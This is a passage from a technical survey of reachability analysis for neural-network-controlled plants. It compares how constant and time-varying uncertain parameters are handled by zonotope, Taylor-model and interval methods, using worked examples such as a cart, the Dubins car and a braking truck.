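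The analyst can also use the formula to find which masses are dangerous, which a plain set of positions would not allow. If the wall is at 1.8 metres, the cart reaches it when ε is at least 0.6, which means p is at least 0.9 and the mass is at most 1.11 kg.

In this representation, the algorithm distinguishes the two uncertainty models by how it assigns numbers. A constant parameter keeps its number for the whole run, while a disturbance gets a new one at every step, as it does in Trapiello and colleagues' method. If the algorithm gives a constant parameter new numbers, the enclosure becomes too large but remains valid. If it keeps one number for a quantity that varies, the enclosure is wrong. In the scalar loop, the algorithm would then compute 0.2d after two steps, although a varying w can produce 1.8d.

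### Polynomials in the parameter

Weighted sums are not enough when uncertain quantities multiply each other. Lew and Pavone's example x(k+1) = θx(k), with θ between 1 and 2 and a start at 1, shows the difficulty. Let θ = 1.5 + 0.5ε. After two steps

x(2) = (1.5 + 0.5ε)² = 2.25 + 1.5ε + 0.25ε²

A zonotope cannot include an ε² term. The product rule of Trapiello and colleagues replaces ε² with its range, [0, 1], and represents that range using a new symbol η. This gives x(2) = 2.375 + 1.5ε + 0.125η, which lies between 0.75 and 4, while the true range is 1 to 4. The error is small, but part of the state now depends on η, which has no connection to θ, and each further product adds more such terms.

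A Taylor model consists of a polynomial in the symbols, including p, plus an interval called the remainder that bounds the polynomial's error. In *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, Goubault and Putot (2019) describe how to build one for each time step of a differential equation. The algorithm first finds a rough enclosure of the solution for the whole step. It then expands the solution as a polynomial in time, whose coefficients come from repeatedly differentiating the plant equation. The last term, evaluated over the rough enclosure, bounds the truncation error. If p is constant, this requires only derivatives of the plant equation with respect to the state, but if p varies, each further coefficient also requires a bound on a further time derivative of p.

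Goubault and Putot's main example is a car that a simple linear controller drives towards a reference position one metre away. The two controller gains are uncertain by about 2 percent. With constant gains, the enclosure over five seconds took about one second to compute and proved that the car never reaches the reference position, so it cannot overshoot. When the gains could vary at a rate of at most 2 per second, the enclosure became larger. Some of that growth may come from the computation rather than the gains' extra freedom. Goubault and Putot also compute inner approximations, which are sets that lie entirely inside the reachable set. These lay farther from the enclosure when the gains varied, and they take this as a sign of lost precision.

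After a safety proof fails, an inner approximation can show that the danger is real, because if it intersects the forbidden set, the system can reach that set. The inner approximation for the car's constant gains proves that some allowed gains bring the car within 5 centimetres of the reference position in under four seconds.

Polynomial zonotopes are closely related to Taylor models. Huang and colleagues define one as the set of all points

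c + Σᵢ (∏ₖ αₖ^Eₖᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ hⱼ

in which every α and β ranges over [−1, 1], c, gᵢ and hⱼ are fixed vectors, and the exponents Eₖᵢ are whole numbers. An α can occur in several terms, in powers and in products, and has an identifier. A parameter belongs among the α's. Each β occurs in one term only and has no identifier. The β's take the place of a Taylor model's remainder, but they can form a slanted zonotope where the Taylor model has a box. Kochdumper and colleagues credit this difference for avoiding the rapid growth of remainders that they see in tools based on Taylor models.

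Polynomial zonotopes can be added in two ways. The Minkowski sum adds every point of one set to every point of the other, treating the sets as independent. The exact sum first matches identifiers, so that a factor shared by both sets takes the same value in each. For example, if α lies between −1 and 1, the exact sum of the first three terms of the exponential series, 1 + α + α²/2, is [0.5, 2.5]. The Minkowski sum is [0, 2.5], because it combines α = −1 in the second term with α = 0 in the third.

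Polynomial zonotopes are harder to check at the end, because deciding whether one touches a forbidden set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The usual approach splits the set into many ordinary zonotopes. Huang and colleagues report that plotting a single set with 60 splits took about two hours and still gave a poor approximation in places.

### A reachability algorithm for constant matrices

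Huang and colleagues treat constant parameters most explicitly, for linear plants dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where the matrices A and B are fixed but unknown and the input u varies. Because the plant is linear, the reachable set is the sum of the effect of the start state, e^(At)x(0), and the accumulated effect of the input.

The uncertain parameters enter through a matrix zonotope,

A = A₀ + ρ₁A₁ + … + ρ_w A_w

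in which each factor ρ ranges over [−1, 1] and has an identifier. Multiplying this matrix by a polynomial zonotope produces products of the ρ's with the α's already present. If the same ρ appears on both sides, its exponents add up, so ρ times ρ becomes ρ². The algorithm therefore uses the same unknown matrix each time it multiplies.

Algorithm 1 of the paper works as follows.

1. It treats time within the first step as one more symbol. It then computes e^(At)x(0) for the whole step by adding the terms of the exponential series with the exact sum. An interval matrix bounds the terms beyond the cut-off.
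2. It computes the effect of the input over the same step and adds it to the first part, again with the exact sum.
3. For each later step, it multiplies the previous start-state part by e^(AΔt), with the identifiers of A unchanged.
4. It multiplies the previous input part by the same e^(AΔt) and adds the effect of the new input. Before adding, an operation called FRESH gives new identifiers to every symbol of the new input effect except those that belong to A and B.
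5. It reduces the number of terms in both parts when they become too large, then adds the parts to get the reachable set for that step.

Step 4 treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently, keeping the matrices' identifiers but renewing the input's. The paper's separate algorithm for time-varying parameters renews the matrices' identifiers too.

Step 5 is unavoidable in long runs because multiplying a set of h terms by a matrix with w uncertain factors gives h + w + wh terms, and computing one matrix exponential takes several such multiplications.

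The earlier method of Althoff, Krogh and Stursberg, in *Analyzing Reachability of Linear Dynamic Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, also assumes constant parameters but uses ordinary zonotopes. It first encloses the set M(r) of all matrices e^(Ar) for a time step of length r. In this calculation it keeps the dependency on A up to the second-order term of the series and evaluates the higher terms independently, since they contribute little over a short step. It then repeats

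R_k = M(r)·R_(k−1) + P₀

where P₀ encloses the effect of the input during one step. This product pairs every matrix in M(r) with every state in R_(k−1), whichever matrix led to that state. The enclosure therefore also contains all the runs in which A jumps to a new value at each step. The model says that the parameters are constant, but from the second step on, the computed set is valid for parameters that change between steps too.

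Within a single step, the method does benefit from dependencies between matrix entries. A resistance or capacitance appears in many entries of an electrical circuit's matrix, and a matrix zonotope represents how these entries change together, whereas an interval matrix treats them as independent. For a transmission line with 40 state variables, Althoff and colleagues found that the matrix zonotope gave a much tighter enclosure but took 388 seconds to compute, compared with 37 seconds for the interval matrix.

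Huang and colleagues compare the two methods on the Dubins car, which moves at 10 metres per second with an unknown constant turning rate of up to a quarter turn per second in either direction. Each turning rate leads to exactly one position after two seconds, so the reachable positions form a curve. It runs from 12.7 metres on the left, through a point 20 metres straight ahead, to 12.7 metres on the right. Because a zonotope is convex, any zonotope that encloses the curve must also contain points that are not on it, such as the point 10 metres straight ahead. The polynomial zonotope follows the curve closely. Computing it took 0.25 seconds, with one time step and 60 terms of the series. The older method took 0.18 seconds but produced a much larger set.

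Neither method includes a neural network. In a neural loop, the symbol for p has to survive the network as well as the plant.

### Where a neural loop loses the parameter

The largest losses occur when a tool bounds the network's output with a box. In the cart's second period, the correct output is −2 newtons for every mass. Bounding the two neurons separately gives [0.5, 1] for the first and [0, 0.5] for the second, and combining these gives a force between −6 and 2 newtons. Even with p tracked exactly in the plant, the cart's computed position after two seconds then ranges from 0 to 4 metres, although no sequence of masses takes it past 2.5 metres.

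Replacing the network's output with the tightest possible box can be just as harmful. In the overcorrecting loop, the plant is x + 0.1u + w and the network computes u = −18x. After one step, x lies in [−d, d], so the tightest correct interval for u is [−18d, 18d]. If the tool keeps only that interval, its bound on |x| grows to 3.8d after two steps and 11.6d after three, even with a single symbol for w. Losing only the fact that w is constant would make the bound no looser than the one for a time-varying disturbance, which is 5d in this loop. Losing the link between x and u removes the feedback from the calculation, so the bound grows without limit.

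A tool avoids this by describing the output as a function of the symbols in the state. Trapiello and colleagues do it neuron by neuron. Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron ranges from l to h. If l is at least zero or h at most zero, the neuron is exactly linear over the set and nothing is lost. Otherwise they replace max(0, z) with

h/(h − l) · z + γ + γη, where γ = −lh/(2(h − l))

and η is a new symbol for the error. Everything that z inherited from p passes through in the first term. For a plant x⁺ = sin(x) − u + 0.1w with x between 0 and 1, they obtain a next state of 0.35 plus or minus 0.45. Had they combined the ranges of sin(x), u and w as intervals, the half-width would have been 0.85.

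A wider range of masses shows what the error term does. Let the cart weigh between 1 and 4 kg, so that p lies between 0.25 and 1. A heavy cart now covers less than half a metre in the first second, so the second neuron is active for light carts and inactive for heavy ones. The formula gives

u = −(8/3)p + (2/3)η

The first term still depends on the mass, while the second is an error of up to 0.67 newtons that is independent of it. The position after two seconds becomes 3p − (4/3)p² + (1/3)pη, which lies between 0.58 and 2 metres, so the proof for the wall at 2.2 metres still holds. The true range is 0.75 to 2 metres. If the mass could change between the two seconds, the cart could reach 2.75 metres.

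Quadratic approximations have smaller errors than linear ones. For a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 1, the linear formula has an error of ±1/4, and Trapiello and colleagues' quadratic formula has an error of ±1/16. Kochdumper and colleagues also use quadratic approximations and fit each one to the range of the neuron's input. Exact bounds on that range would take too long to compute for every neuron, so they use a tight enclosure of the bounds.

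These errors build up. Each period adds new symbols unrelated to p, so they behave like a disturbance that varies at every step. In the overcorrecting loop, an error of up to e per period can accumulate to 5e, even if w is constant.

Order reduction also loosens the bounds. To limit computing time, a tool caps the number of symbols and merges the least important ones into new, unrelated ones. It usually judges importance by the size of a symbol's current effect, which can be misleading for a parameter. After two steps of the overcorrecting loop, the effect of ε on x is only 0.2d, though one step later it would be 0.84d. If the tool replaces 0.2dε with 0.2dη, the bound for the third step rises from 0.84d to 1.16d. State augmentation gives some protection because the augmented state contains w itself. The vector for ε is then (0.2d, d), and a tool that ranks vectors by length will probably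 keep it. The ranking depends on units, however, so a friction coefficient of 0.01 may need rescaling when positions are in the hundreds.

Many tools also discard all symbols at the end of a control period, because one program handles the network, another handles the plant, and the two exchange only sets. Trapiello and colleagues find this in several combinations of tools. Other methods keep the link between state and control within a period but break it from one period to the next. Kochdumper and colleagues similarly criticize JuliaReach for losing dependencies when it encloses Taylor models in zonotopes before passing them to the network.

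Each time a tool puts (x, p) back into a box, it allows p to change once. Boxing at every update therefore gives the same bound as letting p change at every update. If the tool boxes the overcorrecting loop only at every second step, the bound approaches 1.44d instead of 5d. The true maximum for a constant w is d. A tool that cannot keep symbols for the whole run can still tighten the bound by keeping them for a few periods at a time.

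The fullest version of this idea is to analyse several periods at once. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, unroll the loop into one large network that computes the state after t steps directly from the start state and the disturbances. Their method requires the plant model to be a network itself. A disturbance enters the large network as t separate inputs, whereas a constant parameter would enter as one input connected to all t copies of the plant.

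They prove that this one-shot analysis is never looser than boxing at every step, for any verifier that treats the layers of the network separately in a sense they define. The proof allows an input to feed any number of later layers, so it also covers a shared parameter. It applies to exact mixed-integer verifiers, linear programming, and methods that propagate linear bounds backwards through the network, but not to forward propagation of linear bounds. For a network that imitates a two-dimensional oscillator, they found that the forward method gave looser bounds in one shot than step by step. Keeping a dependency in the problem therefore doesn't guarantee a tighter result, since the verifier also has to use it. The unrolled network is t times as large as the original, which limits the approach to short runs.

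### Splitting the parameter range

If a tool does not keep track of the fact that p is constant, an analyst can still get a tight result by splitting P into cells, running the tool from start to finish on each cell, and taking the union of the resulting sets. This is sound because every constant value of p lies in some cell and stays there. The tool may still treat p as varying within a cell, but only over that cell's small range.

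Divide the range [−d, d] of w in the overcorrecting loop into m equal cells. Each has a centre c and a half-width of d/m. The constant part c moves the state to c/1.8 in the long run. The rest of w is at most d/m in size, and the boxes treat it as varying, so it adds at most 5d/m. The outermost cell gives the largest bound:

| Cells m | Long-run bound on the state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00d |
| 2 | 2.78d |
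| 5 | 1.44d |
| 10 | 1.00d |
| 100 | 0.60d |
| Exact value for constant w | 0.56d |

Splitting a parameter's range into m cells reduces the error in proportion to 1/m, so ten cells remove nine tenths of it. With q uncertain parameters and m cells for each, the analysis takes m^q runs. At ten cells per parameter, three parameters require a thousand runs and six require a million. The runs are independent and can be done in parallel, but their number still grows exponentially with q. It often makes sense to split only the one or two parameters that matter most and track the others symbolically.

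Well-placed cells can do better than the general rule. For the cart with a mass between 1 and 4 kg, a single cut at 2 kg is enough to make the result exact. In the second period, both neurons are active in the lighter cell, and only the first is active in the heavier cell. The network is therefore linear in each cell, so the error symbol η disappears, and the union of the two results is 0.75 to 2 metres.

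Splitting the parameter range can also determine whether a bound exists. The oscillator with 5 percent damping becomes unstable only if its stiffness can switch by more than about ±16 percent. If the stiffness is uncertain by ±30 percent and the tool does not keep its value from one short time step to the next, the enclosure has to include growing oscillations. Two equal cells are too few because the lower one spans ±17.6 percent of its own middle value, slightly above the limit for that stiffness. With three cells, none spans more than ±12.5 percent, so switching within a cell cannot make the oscillations grow. The enclosure may still grow because of its shape, a problem called the wrapping effect. Althoff and colleagues encountered this problem in their transmission line, where the smallest damping ratio was 0.016. They suggest subdividing the uncertain parameters to reduce it, though this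 takes more computing time.

Running each cell separately is not valid for a parameter that varies in time, because its value can move from one cell to another during the run. With ten cells, the separate runs of the overcorrecting loop bound the state after two steps by 0.36d, but a disturbance that switches from −d to d, two values that no single cell contains, brings the state to 1.8d. For a valid result, the analyst would have to continue every state from every cell under the values of all the cells at each step. Small cells may still tighten the enclosure of a single nonlinear step, but the union then covers the whole time-varying set V(k) again.

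## Computing with a parameter that may change at any time

If p may change at every step, the analyst applies the whole parameter set to every state in V(k) each time and does not have to track which value of p led to which state. The link between a state and its control input still matters.

### Adding a disturbance at every step

The simplest case is a linear loop x(k+1) = Ax(k) + w(k), where w(k) can be any element of a set W. The next reachable set is

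V(k+1) = A·V(k) ⊕ W

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds every element of W to every element of A·V(k). The Minkowski sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends.

In the overcorrecting loop x(k+1) = −0.8x(k) + w(k), V(k) is an interval from −r to r. Multiplying by −0.8 shrinks r to 0.8r, and the Minkowski sum with [−d, d] adds d. Starting from zero, r is d, 1.8d and 2.44d after the first three steps. These values are exact because w can take a new value at every step, independently of x. Interval arithmetic gave far too large a bound for a constant w because it treated x and w as independent when they were not.

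With several states, boxes lose accuracy again because A can rotate or shear them. Althoff, Le Guernic and Krogh (2011), in *Reachable Set Computation for Uncertain Time-Varying Linear Systems*, use zonotopes instead, partly because multiplication by A and Minkowski sums are exact for zonotopes and take little computation. Each symbol in a zonotope multiplies a vector called a generator. Multiplying a zonotope by A means multiplying its centre and every generator by A. The Minkowski sum adds the centres and puts the generators of both sets into one list, so the list grows by the same number of generators at every step.

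The effect of an uncertain parameter can sometimes also be added with a Minkowski sum. After one second, the cart's position and velocity are (p, 2p). Without any force they would become (3p, 2p) one second later, and braking with 2 newtons adds (−q, −2q), where q is the value of p during the second period. As p and q vary, each of these two vectors traces a line segment, and the Minkowski sum of the segments is V(2), a parallelogram of area 1. The sum gives the right set because the network brakes equally hard in every state. If the force differed between states, the parameter's effect would depend on the state, and the analyst couldn't compute it separately and add it.

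A parameter that multiplies the state always causes this difficulty. Take x(k+1) = θx(k) again, with θ between 1 and 2 and a start at 1, and let θ change between the steps. Each use of θ now needs its own symbol:

x(2) = (1.5 + 0.5ε₁)(1.5 + 0.5ε₂) = 2.25 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.75ε₂ + 0.25ε₁ε₂

The true range is 1 to 4. A zonotope cannot include the term ε₁ε₂, so Althoff and colleagues' multiplication rule replaces it with a new symbol between −1 and 1, which gives the wider range 0.5 to 4.

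### Why the matrix exponential no longer applies

In continuous time, a linear plant dx/dt = Ax with a constant matrix has the solution e^(At)x(0), where

e^(At) = I + At + A²t²/2 + …

Now suppose the matrix is A₁ for a time h and then A₂ for another time h. The state becomes e^(A₂h)e^(A₁h)x(0). Multiplying the two exponential series gives a term A₂A₁h² but no term A₁A₂h², because the later matrix is always on the left. Matrix products depend on their order, so in general no exponential of a single allowed matrix gives this result.

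An undamped oscillator with stiffness k shows the difference between a constant and a changing parameter. Its matrix A has the rows (0, 1) and (−k, 0), so for a constant stiffness A² is −k times the identity matrix. If the stiffness changes from k₁ to k₂, the product A₂A₁ is a diagonal matrix with −k₁ in the position entry and −k₂ in the velocity entry. No constant k can produce this matrix because the two entries differ.

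The Peano-Baker series takes the place of the exponential. It gives the matrix Φ(t) that maps x(0) to x(t) for any signal A(t):

Φ(t) = I + ∫₀ᵗ A(σ₁) dσ₁ + ∫₀ᵗ A(σ₁) ∫₀^σ₁ A(σ₂) dσ₂ dσ₁ + …

Each further term integrates a product that has one more matrix than the previous term. If A is constant, the i-th integral is Aⁱtⁱ/i!, and the series becomes the matrix exponential.

The analyst doesn't know the signal A(t), only the set S of matrices that it may take. Althoff and colleagues therefore bound each term of the series for all signals at once:

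1. They replace the i-th integral with a sum over N short intervals of length Δ. Each summand is a product of i matrices, multiplied by Δⁱ.
2. Every matrix in the product belongs to S, whatever the signal. The product therefore belongs to Sⁱ, the set of all products of i matrices chosen separately from S. This set is larger than the set of powers Aⁱ of a single matrix.
3. The sum has about Nⁱ/i! terms. In a convex set, the average of any number of elements is again an element. Since Sⁱ may not be convex, they use its convex hull CH(Sⁱ), the smallest convex set that contains it.
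4. They let Δ shrink to zero while NΔ stays equal to t. The i-th term of the series then lies in (tⁱ/i!)·CH(Sⁱ).

Adding all the orders with Minkowski sums gives an enclosure of every possible Φ(t):

M(t) = I ⊕ t·CH(S) ⊕ (t²/2)·CH(S²) ⊕ …

In practice, a few terms are computed and the rest are bounded by an interval matrix, whose size comes from the tail of an ordinary exponential series.

The enclosure is somewhat too large even for a parameter that varies freely, because M(t) allows a separate choice at each order, although a real signal determines all the integrals together. For dx/dt = −ax with a between 1 and 2, the state after 0.1 seconds is between 0.819 and 0.905 times its starting value. The formula for M(0.1) gives 0.804 to 0.920, a range 35 percent wider. Taking ten steps of 0.01 seconds instead reduces the excess to 3 percent. Althoff and colleagues note that the error vanishes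 as the time step shrinks, but only if the number of generators may grow without limit.

An uncertain input u(t) needs no new theory. They append a constant 1 to the state, so that the input becomes one more column of the uncertain matrix, and apply the same theorem. This gives a set P₀ for the effect of the input over one step of length r, and the whole computation becomes

R_k = M(r)·R_(k−1) ⊕ P₀

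The older zonotope method for constant parameters has the same form, with a set of matrix exponentials as M(r), so it already covers a parameter that jumps between steps. The Peano-Baker version also covers one that changes at any moment within a step. To cover the states between two time points, Althoff and colleagues take the convex hull of the sets at both ends and enlarge it to allow for curved paths.

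### The constant and time-varying algorithms compared

Huang and colleagues use the same theorem with polynomial zonotopes. Their Algorithm 1, for constant parameters, keeps one identifier for each uncertain factor of the matrix. Algorithm 2, for time-varying parameters, gives the factors new identifiers each time the matrix occurs, even within a single product, so the second-order term in Algorithm 2 is a product of two matrices chosen independently from S.

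| Stage | Algorithm 1, constant parameters | Algorithm 2, time-varying parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the start state, first step | Multiply by e^(At), with the same identifiers for A in every power | Multiply by M(t), with new identifiers for every A and a convex hull at each order |
| Effect of the input, first step | Keep the identifiers of A and B, renew those of u | Renew the identifiers of A, B and u |
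| Set for the first step | Exact sum, with A, B and time in common | Exact sum, with only time in common |
| Moving to the next step | Multiply the start-state part and the input part separately by e^(AΔt), with the identifiers of A unchanged | Multiply the whole previous set by M(Δt), with new identifiers |
| Adding the new input effect | Exact sum with the input part | Minkowski sum with the whole set |
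| Limiting the number of terms | Reduce the two parts separately | Reduce one set |
| Set for the step | Exact sum of the two parts | The reduced set |

Algorithm 2 is shorter because it has no dependence on A or B to preserve from one step to the next.

For the convex hull, Huang and colleagues take two independent copies of each matrix product and mix them with weights λ and 1 − λ. The weight λ is a symbol with the same identifier in both terms, so the weights always add up to one. But mixing two products does not always cover the whole convex hull. With two or more independent parameters, a signal that takes three values within one step can produce a second-order term that requires three products. An analyst who needs a strict proof should check this point. Althoff and colleagues avoid the problem because their matrix sets are convex and so contain every mixture.

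The new identifiers also ensure that no symbol is ever multiplied by itself, so at any fixed time the formula for the state contains products such as ε₁ε₂ but no squares. The formula is therefore linear in each symbol when the others are held fixed, and its largest and smallest values occur where every symbol is −1 or 1. For x(2) in the example with θ, the four corners give 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the exact range is 1 to 4. With n symbols there are 2ⁿ corners, too many to check one by one in a long run, but Huang and colleagues use this structure to speed up the search for the extremes.

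They also tested Algorithm 2 on the Dubins car, for which Algorithm 1 had needed only one time step. For a varying turning rate, they shortened the run to one second and used steps of 0.05 seconds. The computation took 4 seconds instead of 0.25. The zonotope method of Althoff and colleagues took 0.069 seconds for the same task, but its set was convex and less accurate in most regions.

### Disturbances in neural loops

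Everett and colleagues analyse a linear plant in discrete time with a noise term added at every step. They assume only that the noise lies between known bounds, which may differ from step to step. Their method computes the next set one face at a time:

1. It bounds the network's output from above and below by two linear functions of the measurement, which are valid over the current set.
2. For the chosen face, it inserts into the plant equation whichever linear function pushes the state farther outwards.
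3. The next state is now a linear function of the current one, so a linear program, or in simple cases a formula, gives its maximum over the current set.
4. It adds the noise value that pushes farthest in the same direction.

In the overcorrecting loop, the network is linear near zero, so the two bounding functions coincide and the method gives the exact recursion 0.8r + d. Sensor noise enters through the network, so with a slope of −18 and an input factor of 0.1, a measurement error of e changes the next state by 1.8e. The noise is new at every step, so this part of the calculation discards no useful information. However, the method requires known plant matrices, so it cannot directly include an uncertain mass or actuator gain.

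The interval method of Jafarpour and colleagues accepts such parameters because its plant equation has the form dx/dt = f(x, u, w), in which w may multiply the force or a state. The method moves each lower bound at the lowest rate that any allowed w could cause, and each upper bound at the highest. For example, if the cart's mass is between 1 and 2 kg and the force is between 1 and 2 newtons, the lower velocity bound rises at 0.5 metres per second squared and the upper one at 2.

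One simulation of these bounds covers every signal w(t), even though it uses only the two constant endpoints of the interval. A run can leave the box only through one of its faces. When a state touches an upper face, its rate of change in that direction is at most the rate at which the face moves, whatever value w has at that moment and whatever values it had earlier.

One version of Jafarpour and colleagues' method runs the program that bounds the network once per integration step. A tighter version runs it 2n times per step for a plant with n states, but in their vehicle example this barely reduced the size of the boxes. On a quadrotor model with six states, their sets were very similar to those of Everett and colleagues and took 0.047 seconds to compute instead of 0.113.

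Harapanahalli and colleagues bound how fast such boxes can widen. The width can grow exponentially, and the bound depends on how strongly the loop spreads nearby states, how wide the box is at the start, and how loosely the verifier bounds the network. Splitting the box reduces the starting width and can also tighten the network bounds. An analyst can split the box at any step, even if w varies, because every run passes through some piece and can continue from there under every w.

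Taylor-model tools can put a varying disturbance w into the remainder interval. If w adds at most d to the rate of change of a state, it contributes at most hd directly over a step of length h. The tool can widen the interval by that amount and then check that the result also covers the effect of w through the plant's dynamics. No symbol links the interval to the next step, which is correct for a disturbance whose past values don't restrict its future ones.

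*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network. Shen and Chou describe a set of states as c + Az plus an interval, where z contains the symbols for the start state and time. They bound the network with CROWN, a program that computes linear upper and lower bounds, and require both bounds to have the same slope. The network's output is then also a linear function of z plus an interval, so it keeps its dependence on z when it enters the plant. They criticize earlier combinations of the two techniques for typically converting the Taylor model to an interval before the network step.

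Their formal guarantee covers a box of possible start states. They use this box to represent sensing errors, model errors and outside disturbances, and the planner forms a new one each time it replans. The plant equation has no input w(t), so the guarantee does not cover a disturbance that arrives later in the predicted run. Adding that disturbance to the remainder would extend the guarantee to it, but would also make the computed set larger.

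The sets in this work grow considerably even without such an input. For a neural quadrotor controller in continuous time, the median enclosure had 1.9 times the volume of a set estimated by sampling. Over runs five times as long, the ratio was 18.6, excluding the 42 percent of runs whose enclosures had become infinite. Splitting each start set into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24 percent.

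*Reachability Analysis for Continuous Systems*, a page of the CORA toolbox's documentation, lists the choice between constant and time-varying parameters, and also an added disturbance w(t) for linear plants. A neural network may control a plant from any of the listed classes, but not every algorithm in the toolbox accepts every combination.

### Turning a parameter error into an added disturbance

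If a tool accepts only added disturbances, the analyst can still include an uncertain mass. Take a cart with a mass between 0.9 and 1.1 kg and a motor that can push with at most 10 newtons. The model uses a nominal mass of 1 kg, so under a force F its acceleration is F, while the true acceleration is F/m. The error is

w = F·(1/m − 1)

At 0.9 kg, w is 0.111F, and at 1.1 kg it is −0.091F. Since F never exceeds 10 newtons, w never exceeds 1.11 metres per second squared. The analyst replaces the uncertain mass with a disturbance that can vary freely within that bound.

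The new model is sound for both a constant and a varying mass because it allows every acceleration that either can cause, but it also allows many that neither can. When the motor applies a force of 0.5 newtons, the true error is at most 0.056, while the model allows an error of up to 1.11, about twenty times as much. When the motor applies no force, the mass makes no difference, but the model still allows the full disturbance.

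This matters most near the target, where the forces are small. Suppose the network pulls the cart towards the target with 10 newtons per metre of distance and provides a damping ratio of 0.7. The real cart comes to rest at the target no matter how its mass varies within the interval. In the model with the added disturbance, a constant push of 1.11 holds the cart 11 centimetres from the target, and the worst varying push moves it 12 centimetres away. No reachability algorithm can therefore use this model to prove that the cart stops within 5 centimetres of the target.

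Much of this loss is avoidable. At each step, the tool has already bounded the network's output over the current set. If those bounds put the force between −2 and 2 newtons, the disturbance for that step needs to be only 0.22. As the cart approaches the target, the forces and the disturbance shrink, so the enclosure can shrink toward the target too. The method of Everett and colleagues already allows a different noise bound at each step. It also helps a little to use the middle of the range of 1/m as the nominal value, which corresponds to a mass of 0.99 kg and reduces the largest error from 1.11 to 1.01.

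The bound of 1.11 depends on the limit of 10 newtons. If the motor cannot push harder than that, the bound always holds. If the analyst has instead assumed that the cart stays in a region where the network's output is below 10 newtons, the proof must also show that the enclosure never leaves this region. Otherwise the bound on the disturbance may be too small, and the result is unsound.

### One mass in two equations

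Bounding each equation separately causes another loss when the same parameter appears in several equations. For example, a puck with a mass between 0.9 and 1.1 kg starts at rest on a frictionless table, and a force of 10 newtons pushes it at 45 degrees to the x-axis. Its acceleration along each axis is 7.07/m, where m is its mass. The puck stays on the line x = y even if its mass changes during the run, because the same mass applies in both directions at every moment. After one second, it is between 3.21 and 3.93 metres along each axis.

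If the analyst gives each equation its own interval for 1/m, the puck can be light in the x direction and heavy in the y direction at the same time. The computed set becomes a square with sides of 0.71 metres and corners half a metre from the line. A proof that the puck stays in a narrow lane along the line would then fail, although the real puck never leaves the line. No mass signal produces these extra states, so they add conservatism beyond that of the time-varying model. To avoid this, both equations can share one symbol for 1/m within a step, which the algorithm replaces with a new symbol after the step.

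Matrix zonotopes provide symbols that several matrix entries can share. Althoff and colleagues tested them on a plant with five states, in which one varying parameter shifts nine entries of the matrix together. An interval matrix with the same bounds lets those entries vary independently, and it gave a visibly larger reachable set. Interval embedding has the same weakness, because it computes each bound with its own worst-case w.

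Even a matrix zonotope helps only if the parameter enters linearly. In another example by Althoff and colleagues, a truck brakes from 33 metres per second. Its equations contain the velocity v as v, 1/v and 1/v². They bound these three terms separately, so the computation can combine a high v with a high 1/v, which no single velocity can produce. They limit the loss of precision by computing new bounds every 0.01 seconds. At the start, the velocity is uncertain by 0.25 metres per second, so 1/v varies by less than 1 percent in either direction.

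### What each approach costs

A varying parameter adds no state to the plant and needs no grid of parameter cells, so a single run is enough. That run may be harder, though, because an added disturbance contributes a fixed number of generators per step, while multiplying by an uncertain matrix adds more generators the more there already are. With a single uncertain factor, a set with one generator has 3 after one multiplication, 7 after two and 2,047 after ten.

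Tools therefore merge generators, which enlarges the set a little each time. Althoff and colleagues allowed at most 100 generators in their five-state example and computed 100 steps in 0.16 seconds. For plants with 100 states, the computation took 3.6 seconds with an interval matrix, 8.7 seconds with one uncertain factor and 99 seconds with four.

Converting the parameter error to an added disturbance avoids the multiplication, because the plant then has a single known matrix. Althoff and colleagues point out that, for linear plants of this kind, an earlier algorithm computes the reachable sets without carrying the enlargements from one step into the next. The conversion makes the computation easier but the model less tight, and which approach gives the smaller set depends on how much the force varies over the run.

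Allowing more variation can even produce a proof where a more exact model does not. The braking truck's controller switches gains at 20 and 30 metres per second. The standard analysis intersects the reachable set with each switching boundary, and each intersection enlarges the set. Althoff and colleagues instead let the gains vary freely over both settings while the set crosses a boundary. Their analysis took 38 seconds instead of 85 and proved that the truck does not roll over, which the standard analysis failed to prove.

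## What benchmarks and simulations show

Tests on larger plants with real tools are harder to interpret than the small examples, because in some tests one of the two parameter models is chosen in advance, and in others the model used is never stated.

### The Dubins car

Huang and colleagues analysed one plant, the Dubins car, under both models. The car drives at 10 metres per second and turns at up to π/2 radians per second in either direction. Its states are two positions and two velocities. The turning rate appears in the plant matrix, where it rotates the velocity without changing the speed. The table lists their settings. The zonotope order limits the number of generators per state.

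| Turning rate | Method | Run | Time step | Series terms | Zonotope order | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Polynomial zonotopes | 2 s | 2 s | 60 | 60 | 0.25 s |
| Constant | Zonotopes | 2 s | 0.05 s | 6 | 100 | 0.18 s |
| Varying | Polynomial zonotopes | 1 s | 0.05 s | 6 | 80 | 4 s |
| Varying | Zonotopes | 1 s | 0.05 s | 4 | 30 | 0.069 s |

The runs with a varying rate are half as long, so these results don't show how much a varying rate enlarges the set over two seconds.

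The exact sets are easy to calculate, though. After t seconds at a constant rate p, the car is (10/p)(1 − cos pt) metres to the side of its original line and (10/p) sin pt metres ahead. If the rate varies, the heading θ can follow any curve whose slope stays between −π/2 and π/2. The distance to the side is then the integral of 10 sin θ over time, and the distance ahead is the integral of 10 cos θ.

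In the first second, the heading cannot pass 90 degrees. Up to that angle, a larger heading means more sideways speed and less forward speed. A steady turn at the full rate therefore takes the car farthest to the side, 6.4 metres, and least far ahead, also 6.4 metres. A car that never turns gets farthest ahead, at 10 metres. Both models therefore give the same bounding box for the position.

Constant and time-varying turn rates give different results once the heading matters as well. If a car turns right at the full rate for half a second and then left at the full rate for half a second, it points straight ahead again but is 3.7 metres to the right of its original line. With a constant rate, a car points straight ahead after one second only if it never turned, so it is still on the line. A requirement that a car pointing straight ahead must be within 2 metres of the line therefore holds for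 every constant rate but fails for this varying one.

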